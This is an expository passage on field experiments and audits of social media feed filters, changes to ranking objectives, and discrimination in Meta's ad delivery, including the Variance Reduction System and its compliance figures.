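Two experiments on Facebook around the 2020 US election tested filters for three months. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, who also ran the chronological-feed experiment, removed all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers. These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less overall. The filter also removed useful information, and the users knew less about the news. Their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change.

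In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) demoted everything from friends, groups and Pages that a Facebook classifier predicted to share the user's politics. They included non-political posts, partly because these can also signal which side someone is on. They chose the strongest demotion that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty. The study covered 23,377 volunteers.

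| Share of posts viewed | Usual feed | Like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From politically opposed sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources that were neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

Posts from politically mixed sources replaced more of the lost like-minded posts than posts from opposing sources did. The average user saw fewer uncivil posts, down from about 8.4 a day to 7.2. Time on Facebook did not change significantly, so a filter can change much of the feed without driving people away.

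None of the eight main measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, changed detectably. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them, and none of the 272 subgroup comparisons was significant. Nyhan and colleagues point out that political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw, and that people also get information from other sources, such as friends and television. As in the chronological-feed experiment, three months may have been too short to undo earlier effects, and the emergency ranking changes that Bagchi and colleagues identified affected the comparison groups.

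Which posts a filter targets may also matter. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts because of who had shared them, and most of those posts were not hostile to anyone. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that a browser extension did change affective polarization when it reranked posts on X that expressed partisan animosity. The null result on Facebook therefore doesn't show that every filter would leave polarization unchanged.

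### Hiding toxic posts

Researchers can also add a filter without the platform's help. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic text from a random group for six weeks without notifying them. It used a classifier to hide any text that at least three in ten people were predicted to find toxic, which was about 7 per cent of posts, comments and replies. The average toxicity of what these users saw in the browser fell by 73 per cent.

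They also used the platforms less. Time on Facebook fell by 9.2 per cent, or 1.3 minutes a day, and they saw 27 per cent fewer adverts there and 6 per cent fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, mostly other social media such as Reddit. Some of them probably saw toxic posts there instead, so the 73 per cent figure overstates the fall in their total exposure.

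The most encouraging result was that the average toxicity of treated users' own posts and comments fell by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they had written. Kalra found a much weaker response on TipTop, where people who saw fewer toxic posts shared a larger proportion of them, but sharing someone else's post is different from writing an insult. People often write hostile comments in reply to other hostile comments, and the extension hid many of those. If a platform applied such a filter to everyone, the effect could grow, because each user would also face less hostility from the others.

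The fall in use could have had another cause, such as the extension slowing down the page. In January 2026, the researchers registered a further experiment to check this (AEA RCT Registry, *Perception of browser extension*, 2026). Their pilot evidence suggested that delay made no difference. A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people also supports their explanation. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing extra for doing so.

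People who opened the comments were not necessarily glad to see the posts. The survey also asked how much participants would need to be paid to read similar posts again. There was suggestive evidence that they wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, but swearing made no significant difference. An engagement objective would reward both kinds of post for the clicks they attract.

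*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, reports that filtering out toxic content made users' mental health worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the proportion of people above a screening threshold for moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. The paper suggests that users felt lonelier, and that they compared themselves less favourably with others once the worst behaviour was out of sight. The result is surprising and comes from a working paper, but it is a reason to measure how users feel as well as what they see.

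### What the recommender can undo

The Facebook and browser experiments suggest that a filter left in place can keep working even when the recommender's goal stays the same. In Nyhan and colleagues' study, the reduced share of posts from like-minded sources stayed fairly stable throughout the three months, and the ranking did not gradually raise it again.

The ranking did not adapt to the filter either. On 2 and 3 November, a technical fault interrupted the demotion, and treated users' exposure to like-minded sources briefly rose. They had been reacting to the altered feed for more than five weeks by then, yet the underlying ranking still favoured those sources. Similarly, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that, before the extension hid anything, the posts the platforms sent to treated users were just as toxic, on average, as those sent to the control group.

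This second result is limited because a few hundred people cannot do much to retrain a model that serves billions, and they could still react to toxic posts on their phones. But it indicates that the platforms did not adjust the individual feeds of people who had stopped responding to toxic posts in the browser.

Reactions to a filtered feed may even strengthen the ranking's original tendency to favor like-minded posts. Nyhan and colleagues found that treated users were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to engage with each opposing one. They interpret this as people seeking out congenial content. Selection could also explain it, since only the most appealing like-minded posts would have scored high enough to be shown despite the demotion. Either way, a model trained on these reactions would be unlikely to rank like-minded posts lower once the filter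 was removed.

A one-off demotion has a lasting effect only if it changes users' tastes or the posts that people make. Suppose that 5 per cent of the people who see a provocative post reply to it, and that a platform halves the scores of such posts for a month. Fewer people see them during that month, but if 5 per cent of those who do still reply, the predicted reply rate stays the same. When the demotion ends, the posts return to their old positions.

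The effect of a one-off boost can last if it reveals engagement that the recommender had missed, as Luo and colleagues believe the sleep reminders did. Recommenders are more likely to miss engagement than to keep overestimating it. A recommender that overestimates a video's appeal shows it widely and soon collects data that corrects the estimate, but if it underestimates the appeal, it shows the video to hardly anyone and the error can persist. The effects of temporary corrections to the content will therefore tend to last when the corrections increase engagement and fade when they reduce it, regardless of what their designers intended.

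A company could keep reactions to a well-being campaign out of its training data, but the chatbot experiments showed that filtering training examples can still let harmful behaviour through. A filter that stays in place avoids this problem for the posts it catches. In these experiments, as on TipTop, too few users had the altered feed to give creators a reason to change their posts. If a filter covered a whole platform, people who made toxic or partisan posts would have a reason to find versions it missed, and a recommender with the same objective would promote whichever versions drew the most engagement.

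## Field experiments that changed what the ranking rewards

Instead of withholding data or filtering content, a company can change the recommender's objective. Retailers can test this on their own sites and see the effect on sales within days. Researchers who study polarization rarely get to change a platform's objective, so most rearrange its output in people's browsers. Evidence about changes the platforms made themselves comes mainly from leaked documents and company announcements.

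### Clicks or purchases

In *Clicks Versus Conversion*, Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025) changed what the ranking model predicted and kept almost everything else the same. They work for Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer, and tested the row of similar items on each product page in its shops. A model scored every candidate item, and the row showed the items in order of score. One model predicted whether the customer would click on an item, another whether they would add it to the cart, and a third whether they would buy it. All three had the same features available, such as prices, ratings and past sales.

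Clicks are far more common than purchases, so a click model can usually learn from more data. The researchers removed this advantage by training each model on three million examples. For twelve days in spring 2025, they randomly assigned visitors to one of the three models or to a baseline that sorted items by similarity alone.

Relative to the baseline, the purchase model raised the value of sales more than five times as much as the click model did. The factor of five is imprecise because the click model's effect on sales was too small to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two models was statistically significant. The purchase model also slightly lowered the click rate, so a team that measured only clicks would have rejected it. The click model didn't raise clicks, probably because the similarity ordering already captured what people click on.

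Similarity in browsing behaviour was the most important input for all the models, but they differed in what else they relied on. The click model depended mainly on product ratings, while the purchase model depended on whether the customer had already seen the item and how well it was selling. Withholding a customer's browsing history would therefore probably affect the purchase model more. How much an input restriction changes a feed depends partly on what the recommender predicts.

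The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the target, because Weiss and colleagues trained each model only on displays in which at least one item had received the relevant click, cart addition or purchase. The purchase model therefore learned only from displays that led to a purchase. Both targets were commercial, and the researchers measured no harms. The test is good evidence that a new target can change outcomes a great deal with the same features and algorithm, but customers do not necessarily benefit from a target that works better for the shop.

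### What users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with one based on stated preferences. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each of 806 American users. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed, then mixed the two sets and surveyed the user about every tweet.

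Compared with the chronological tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the author's political opponents (0.24). Users felt worse about the other party after reading them (0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, users slightly preferred the ranked ones overall, but they rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets (0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranking increased time spent on the platform, so it was meeting its objective even though users said they valued its political tweets less.

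Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed, with ties broken at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's and was less partisan and hostile.

However, nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the user's own party. Attacks on the opposing party remained about as common as before. The new selection also didn't significantly change how readers felt about either party, compared with Twitter's selection. A recommender that served these stated preferences could therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it less polarizing.

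A small change to the formula avoided much of this problem. When several tweets tied, the researchers chose the ones that were not hostile towards a political group instead of drawing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content and did not increase exposure to the user's own side. But it also added a second aim, because the tie-break reflects a judgement about what is good for public debate rather than what the individual user asked for.

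Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed on the platform or changed their opinions. The pool also had only twenty tweets, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of them. With thousands of candidates, a stated-preference ranking might find civil posts from the other side that users would be happy to see.

A more recent study, described by Northwestern University (2026), supports the finding about engagement. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before an election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Users also came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party. A more diverse feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

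### Less partisan hostility on X

A browser-extension experiment on X that found a change in affective polarization suggests what might happen if a ranking rewarded hostility less. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans during the summer before the 2024 election. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

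After three days of observation, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed all flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, it added flagged posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

Participants rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The estimated effects are similar in size despite very different changes in exposure, but both estimates are imprecise. The true effect of the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference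 was not detectable in the survey afterwards. The researchers did not test whether the change in warmth lasted.

The first version of the paper found no significant effect on the time people spent on X or on how often they liked or reshared posts. But according to ScienceBlog's account of the published version, participants with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on the platform and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. A company would therefore reach different conclusions about the same feed depending on whether it measured likes per post viewed or minutes per day.

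One exploratory result suggests that an engagement formula may promote hostile posts partly because it promotes political ones. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that is the reason, reducing the reward for replies would also demote moderate political discussion, while a penalty on hostility would leave more of that discussion in place.

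Strictly speaking, the extension applied a content filter, because it moved posts after X had ranked them. It could not change which posts X learned to favour over the following weeks, as a penalty inside X's formula would.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X. Stray and colleagues held a competition for alternative rankings, chose three entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 American desktop users to one of the five rankings or to a control group, and collected data from September 2024 to February 2025.

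Only the two rankings that the researchers added themselves scored the posts in the feed by a new formula. Both used classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimate how strongly a text shows certain qualities. *Uprank Bridging* sorted posts and comments by the average of six "bridging" qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other ranking, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, used

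Score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity.

Manipulation here covers scaremongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Toxicity covers insults, threats, attacks on identity and general toxicity. Under either formula, a post moved on average by about 30 per cent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The three competition entries mostly changed the content of the feed, which makes them closer to content filters than to new ranking objectives. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that ran against party stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat. *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. *Add News* inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, chosen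 to match the topics in each user's feed.

The table gives the effects relative to the control group. Affective polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and use is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
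| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042\* | −0.016 | −0.37\* | +0.48\* | −0.22\* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064\* | −0.46\* | +0.36\* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51\* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044\* | −0.068\* | −0.38\* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027\* | −0.038\* | −0.37\* | +0.32\* | −0.20\* |

The overall fall in polarization meets the study's own standard for a real effect, but it is very small. People rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other, and the rankings narrowed that gap by about 1.5 degrees. Taken by itself, that estimate falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level. Stray and colleagues compare it with the rise in American affective polarization, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of that rise. About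 half of the change in the index appears to come from people cooling towards their own party, which narrows the gap but is not what most people hope for from reducing polarization.

Trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for it, or knowledge of the news. Even *Add News*, which was designed to inform people, didn't measurably improve it.

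People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, as measured by an index of questions about meaningful connections, learning something useful, being negatively affected and seeing content that was bad for the world. The decline came mainly from *Challenging Stereotypes* and *Add News*. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post announcing the results, suggests that the rankings had too little testing with users, or that news about the other side is depressing. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* has the most attractive combination of results, with lower polarization and no significant decline in user experience, but the study was too small to establish that it works better than the others.

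### Pooling and attrition

Stray and colleagues pooled the five rankings, as they had planned, which made it possible to detect an effect too small to show up reliably in any single group. All five estimates for polarization are in the same direction, so the average is a useful measure of whether people assigned to one of these rankings became less polarized. It doesn't show that rewarding bridging posts reduces polarization, because *Uprank Bridging* alone had no significant effect and the average includes three rankings that added new material.

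The pooled figures for use are harder to trust. They are supposed to cover all five rankings, but on all three platforms they are within a thousandth of a minute of the combined figures for the two formula-based rankings. A simple average of the five separate estimates would be about −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The pooled figures may therefore cover only the two formula-based rankings. The individual results still support a fall in Facebook use and a mixed effect on X, where four estimates are positive and *Diverse Approval* clearly reduced use.

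Many participants also dropped out. More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. The analysis includes the 9,386 who completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey in January 2025, fewer than the roughly 12,000 planned. Because people dropped out at similar rates in every group, attrition probably did not cause the difference between treatment and control. But those who remained may be unusually patient or interested in politics, and the results may not hold for people who uninstalled the extension.

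Participants also used the altered feeds for less than the six months of data collection. The two formula-based rankings began in early September and the other three in October, and those three did not change Facebook posts until 21 October. By the final survey, participants had used a formula-based ranking for about four months or one of the others for about three. That is still far longer than the single week in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, and long enough for some of the novelty to wear off.

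### The recommender behind the extension

In both experiments, the extension received a list of posts after the platform had ranked them. On X and Reddit, for example, it reordered the first 50. Facebook, Reddit and X had chosen those posts from a much larger supply for their own purposes, and they kept learning from users' reactions for the same purposes. A bridging formula could promote the most compassionate post in the list, but it couldn't retrieve a better one that the platform had discarded. Three of the rankings could insert posts from outside the list, but only from a pool that the researchers had assembled.

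Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, and their reasons are plausible. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users might also share less polarizing posts with their friends, and creators would have a reason to write posts that the new formula favoured.

There is also reason to expect the opposite, because creators and the platform's own models could exploit the classifiers' mistakes. Before the experiment began, the researchers removed a classifier for nuance from their formula because it mostly measured comment length. If a large platform had used it to rank posts, people would have had a reason to write longer comments that were no more nuanced.

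### Facebook's points

Facebook's experience is a warning about how creators may react to a ranking change. In January 2018, the company announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. It changed the weights in its ranking formula to match. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, the formula gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30. The score also depended on how close the people involved were.

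Suppose a family photo gets 100 likes and no comments, while an angry political post gets 20 likes and 10 substantial comments. Under these weights, the photo earns 100 points and the political post earns 320. The company wanted to reward conversation, but the formula scored friendly exchanges and quarrels the same way.

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden's *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) gives a reason to expect trouble from such weights. Posts about political opponents were particularly effective at attracting comments and reactions, above all the angry reaction. The study suggests that the 2018 change may have helped to promote hostility, but it measured which posts drew engagement and did not test the change. The leaked documents give more direct evidence that creators noticed the change. According to the *Journal*, European political parties told Facebook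 that they had shifted towards negative posts because of it, and one Polish party's social media team said the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent.

That is a party's own estimate, and other political events could have contributed. The change to the objective was large, and its stated purpose was users' well-being. It still seems to have made some content worse, because the new signals were no better than the old ones at identifying what the company wanted.

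Facebook's later change to how it weighted the angry reaction had more encouraging results. Since 2017, Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five times as valuable as a like, according to *The Washington Post*'s 2021 report on the company's internal documents. In 2019, its data scientists found that posts that drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company cut the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were no less active on Facebook.

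This is the kind of change shown in the last row of the ranking example. It also shows that one detail of the formula can matter a lot, since comments, reshares and other reactions still earned points. The result came out as a summary of internal findings, so outsiders can't compare the size of the effect with that of other remedies. They also can't rule out that other ranking changes around the 2020 election contributed to it.

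### YouTube's changes of target

*On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 company post by engineering executive Cristos Goodrow, describes two changes to what the recommender rewards. YouTube first relied mainly on clicks, but people often clicked on a video because of a misleading title and soon left. In 2012 it switched to watch time, another measure of engagement, and the number of views immediately fell by 20 per cent. It later supplemented watch time with a measure of satisfaction.

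YouTube accepted the loss of views because it had decided that views were the wrong measure. As in Digitec Galaxus's test, the new objective looked bad on the old metric, and a company that judged every release by views would have cancelled the change. Ranking by watch time weakened the reward for misleading titles, but it strengthened the reward for long sessions, including viewing that people find hard to stop, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

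Milli and colleagues note research showing that many people reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. These findings complicate the earlier criticism that watch time leads viewers towards extreme political videos. Changing YouTube's target would not by itself remove a harmful video that somebody sought out.

YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars to find out which viewing time they valued. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since most viewers never receive or answer a survey, the company trains a model on the answers to predict everyone else's ratings. This could separate enjoyable sessions from compulsive ones if people's ratings reflect that difference. But someone who loves each video may still regret spending the evening watching, and ratings of single videos would not capture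 that regret. YouTube's description of the system does not show how much it reduced any harm.

### Comparing the remedies

On polarization, the experiments with altered rankings found small effects where the Meta experiments of 2020 found none. This difference doesn't establish that changing the objective works better than changing the content. The Facebook experiment that demoted like-minded sources could rule out only effects of at least 0.12 standard deviations, and the effect that Stray and colleagues found, 0.027, would have been far too small for it to detect. They also cite an earlier experiment that changed content by having people subscribe to news outlets from the other side, which reduced polarization by 0.96 degrees.

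Even two results on the same 100-degree scale can measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party alone. Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other, which also shrinks when they like their own party less. If about half of the 1.5 degrees came from people liking their own party less, the comparable figure would be about 0.75 degrees. Stray and colleagues' effect also came after months of treatment on three platforms, while Piccardi and colleagues' came after a week on X among people who already saw a good deal of politics.

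Elsewhere the results don't even share a common scale. Alibaba measured clicks and sales without personal data, TipTop measured toxic views, and Digitec Galaxus measured the value of purchases. The percentages also depend on how much each research team chose to change. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to flagged posts by 91 per cent because they told the extension to demote all of them. This figure describes the strength of the treatment, so comparing it with TipTop's 27 per cent fall in toxic views doesn't show which remedy works better.

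Comparing the changes by how much they reduced use is rougher but more useful. TipTop's random feed cut time on the platform by 35 per cent. The change tested in *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* cut Facebook use by about 7 per cent and increased use of X. Facebook removed the weight on the angry reaction without a reported loss of activity, but Nyhan and colleagues' filter also left time on Facebook unchanged while reducing uncivil posts. Well-targeted changes of either kind seem to reduce use much less than removing personalisation does, but the evidence doesn't show that a new formula is better than a good filter.

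A fair comparison would test all three remedies on one platform at the same time. One group of users would have a recommender without their personal history, another would have one with a filter, and a third would have one with new ranking weights. The company would train the three recommenders separately, so that none learned from users in another group, and adjust each to reduce time on the platform by the same amount. After several months, it would compare exposure to toxic content, polarization and regretted use. None of these experiments met all of these conditions.

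## Audits of advertising delivery after demographic data were removed

Adverts for housing, jobs and credit are a useful test because Facebook tried two remedies on them in turn. In 2019, it removed demographic attributes from a tool that selects audiences for these adverts. In 2023, the company, by then called Meta, began to correct the delivery of a housing advert when its viewers differed too much, by sex or race, from the people eligible to see it. Outside researchers audited both changes by buying adverts and estimating who received them.

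### How a neutral audience can produce skewed delivery

An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an advert, sets a budget and picks a goal, such as clicks. Each time an eligible user reaches a free slot, Meta runs an auction among the adverts that could fill it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

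Total value = bid × predicted action rate + ad quality

The predicted action rate is the estimated probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants. The advert with the highest total value wins. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta bids for them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advertiser bids $2 per click for a lumber-job advert, and the model predicts a click rate of 2 per cent for a man and 1.5 per cent for a woman. Ignoring ad quality, the advert is worth 4 cents in his auction and 3 cents in hers. If the best rival advert is worth 3.5 cents in both, the lumber advert wins every auction for men like him and none for women like her. Because each auction has only one winner, a modest difference in predicted clicks can mean that only men see the advert, even though the advertiser asked to reach both sexes. An advert with a low bid will also go mostly to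 men if other advertisers pay more to reach women, even when both sexes are equally likely to click.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues found evidence of both effects on Facebook. They first ran the same advert at daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55 per cent of the people it reached at very low budgets, but under 45 per cent at high budgets.

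To test the effect of content, researchers ran Facebook adverts with the same target audience and budget at the same time. An advert for bodybuilding reached over 75 per cent men, and one for cosmetics reached over 90 per cent women. The picture caused most of the difference. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither sex's click rate had changed significantly. The researchers also made pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that users saw a white square. Facebook still delivered the invisible "masculine" pictures to more men than the invisible "feminine" ones. This suggests that software classified the pictures and predicted who would respond, without waiting for users to react.

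Facebook reports the sex of the people an advert reaches but not their race, so the researchers used location as a substitute. From North Carolina's voter records, they built an audience of about 900,000 white voters from one group of regions and a similar number of Black voters from another. The region where an advert was delivered then indicated the recipient's race, except in the roughly one-tenth of deliveries that fell outside those regions.

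Adverts for eleven kinds of job targeted this audience at the same time, with the same bidding strategy. In the most extreme case, the adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience for supermarket cashier adverts was up to 85 per cent women, and the audience for taxi job adverts was up to 75 per cent Black. Housing adverts showed little skew by sex, but the Black share of their audience ranged from 51 to 72 per cent.

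The percentage of Black users that a single advert reached is hard to interpret on its own. Only half of the voters on the lists were Black, yet a plain advert for Google, which ran alongside the housing adverts, reached about as high a proportion of Black users as the most skewed housing advert. Differences between adverts are better evidence because all the adverts faced the same competition for the same people, so the differences must come from the adverts' content and from Facebook's predictions about who would respond to it.

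### The same audiences without the demographic fields

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser, such as its customers, and finds other users who resemble them. After the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to modify the tool for housing, job and credit adverts. The modified version, Special Ad Audiences, could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or the profile field showing whom a user is "interested in". It could still use region, profession and online behaviour, and its goal was still to find people similar to those on the list. The change therefore came close to restricting only the tool's inputs, which few of the field experiments on feeds did.

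In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues gave both tools the same deliberately skewed lists of 10,000 voters. For gender, they ran an advert to each resulting audience and recorded whom it reached. For race and politics, they used Facebook's estimates of audience size to calculate what share of a much larger list of North Carolina voters each audience included.

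| People on the list | What the researchers measured | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women among those reached | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men among those reached | over 99% | over 95% |
| All Black | Black voters included / white voters included | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| All white | White voters included / Black voters included | 42.0% / 16.9% | 35.8% / 10.4% |
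| All Democrats | Democrats included / Republicans included | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |
| All Republicans | Republicans included / Democrats included | 50.0% / 28.1% | 47.0% / 25.0% |

The results for age were similar. Lists of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22, with or without the age field.

In the first row for race, Black voters were 3.8 times as likely as white voters to be in the Lookalike audience and 5.1 times as likely to be in the Special Ad audience, which was built without the demographic fields. The increase was probably due to chance, because the skew was slightly smaller in Special Ad audiences than in Lookalike audiences when the researchers repeated the test with 20 fresh lists of each race. The findings on race and politics are less certain than those on gender, because most people in the audiences were not in the voter records.

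The tool could replace the missing fields with proxy variables, even if each proxy was weak. Suppose that a platform has equal numbers of men and women, and that some habit, such as following a certain page, is twice as common among women. A user with that habit is a woman with probability 2/3. If a user has five such habits, and the habits are independent within each sex, the odds that the user is a woman are 2⁵ = 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent.

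This makes it hard to write a rule about proxies. In 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed letting companies defend a model by showing that its inputs were not close proxies for protected characteristics. Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that their results show this approach is flawed. None of the five habits in the example would look like a close proxy on its own.

The tool would use such habits because its goal was still to find people similar to those on a list. If everyone on the list is a woman, any sign of gender helps to find similar people. In the formal models' terms, gender still had a response incentive. Removing that incentive would have required either deleting much of the behavioural data, leaving the tool with little to match on, or giving the tool a different goal.

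Advertisers can reach a skewed audience without intending to discriminate. Sapiezynski and colleagues acted as an employer looking for people like its current staff, and used a list of Facebook employees to create a Special Ad audience. Men were 88 per cent of the people a job advert reached in that audience, compared with 54 per cent in an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second.

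The auction could add a further skew. When Sapiezynski and colleagues sent two job adverts to the Special Ad audience built from random numbers, the people who saw the advert for supermarket work were 72 per cent women, and those who saw the one for artificial intelligence work were 66 per cent men. Facebook had removed the fields it promised to remove, and the researchers do not accuse it of breaking its agreement or implementing the change incorrectly.

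### A correction aimed at the outcome

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta over housing adverts and settled within a week. The government alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on legally protected characteristics, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The settlement included no admission by Meta and no finding of liability. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. It also stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing adverts and agreed to develop what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

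The system measures, separately for sex and race,

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

where the sum runs over the groups. A group's delivered share is its share of the advert's views. Its eligible share comes from everyone who matches the advertiser's criteria, and is the group's share of all the adverts those people saw in the past thirty days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 per cent and men receive 60 per cent of the views, the variance is 10 per cent. If men receive 90 per cent, as in Ali and colleagues' most skewed lumber advert, it is 40 per cent.

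Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta, where they worked, reduces this number. While an advert runs, the system counts its views by group, adding random noise to protect privacy. Meta doesn't store users' race, so it estimates racial shares from surnames and zip codes. A separate model, the controller, then determines whether to adjust the advert's bid for each user. It receives a list of numbers summarising the user and information about which groups have had too few views, but not the user's sex or race. In training, the controller is rewarded for views by members of underserved groups and penalised for views by members of overserved ones.

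The auction then proceeds as usual. In the lumber example, multiplying the bid by 1.2 would raise the advert's value for the woman from 3 to 3.6 cents, enough to beat the rival at 3.5.

The controller can raise bids for women only if its summary of each user indicates who is probably a woman. It therefore uses the same kind of proxies that undermined the 2019 restriction, but to reduce the skew. Meta also has to estimate race to know whether the correction is working, so a complete ban on demographic data would have made this remedy impossible.

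The legal requirement is a constraint, since Meta can pursue its usual goals as long as enough housing adverts stay below a variance limit. But in the software, the correction acts as a second objective. The controller has a different reward from the advertiser's goal, and its multiplier changes a term in the ranking formula while the click predictions and quality score stay the same. The system therefore changes the objective, although it keeps the original one and applies only to certain kinds of advert.

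### The compliance figures

Guidehouse, a firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, reviews compliance every four months. The main measure is coverage, the percentage of housing adverts that stay within a given variance limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for May to August 2024, for adverts with more than 1,000 views:

| Variance limit | Coverage required | Coverage achieved |
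|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the somewhat lower targets for adverts with at least 300 views. Guidehouse had already verified compliance for the last four months of 2023.

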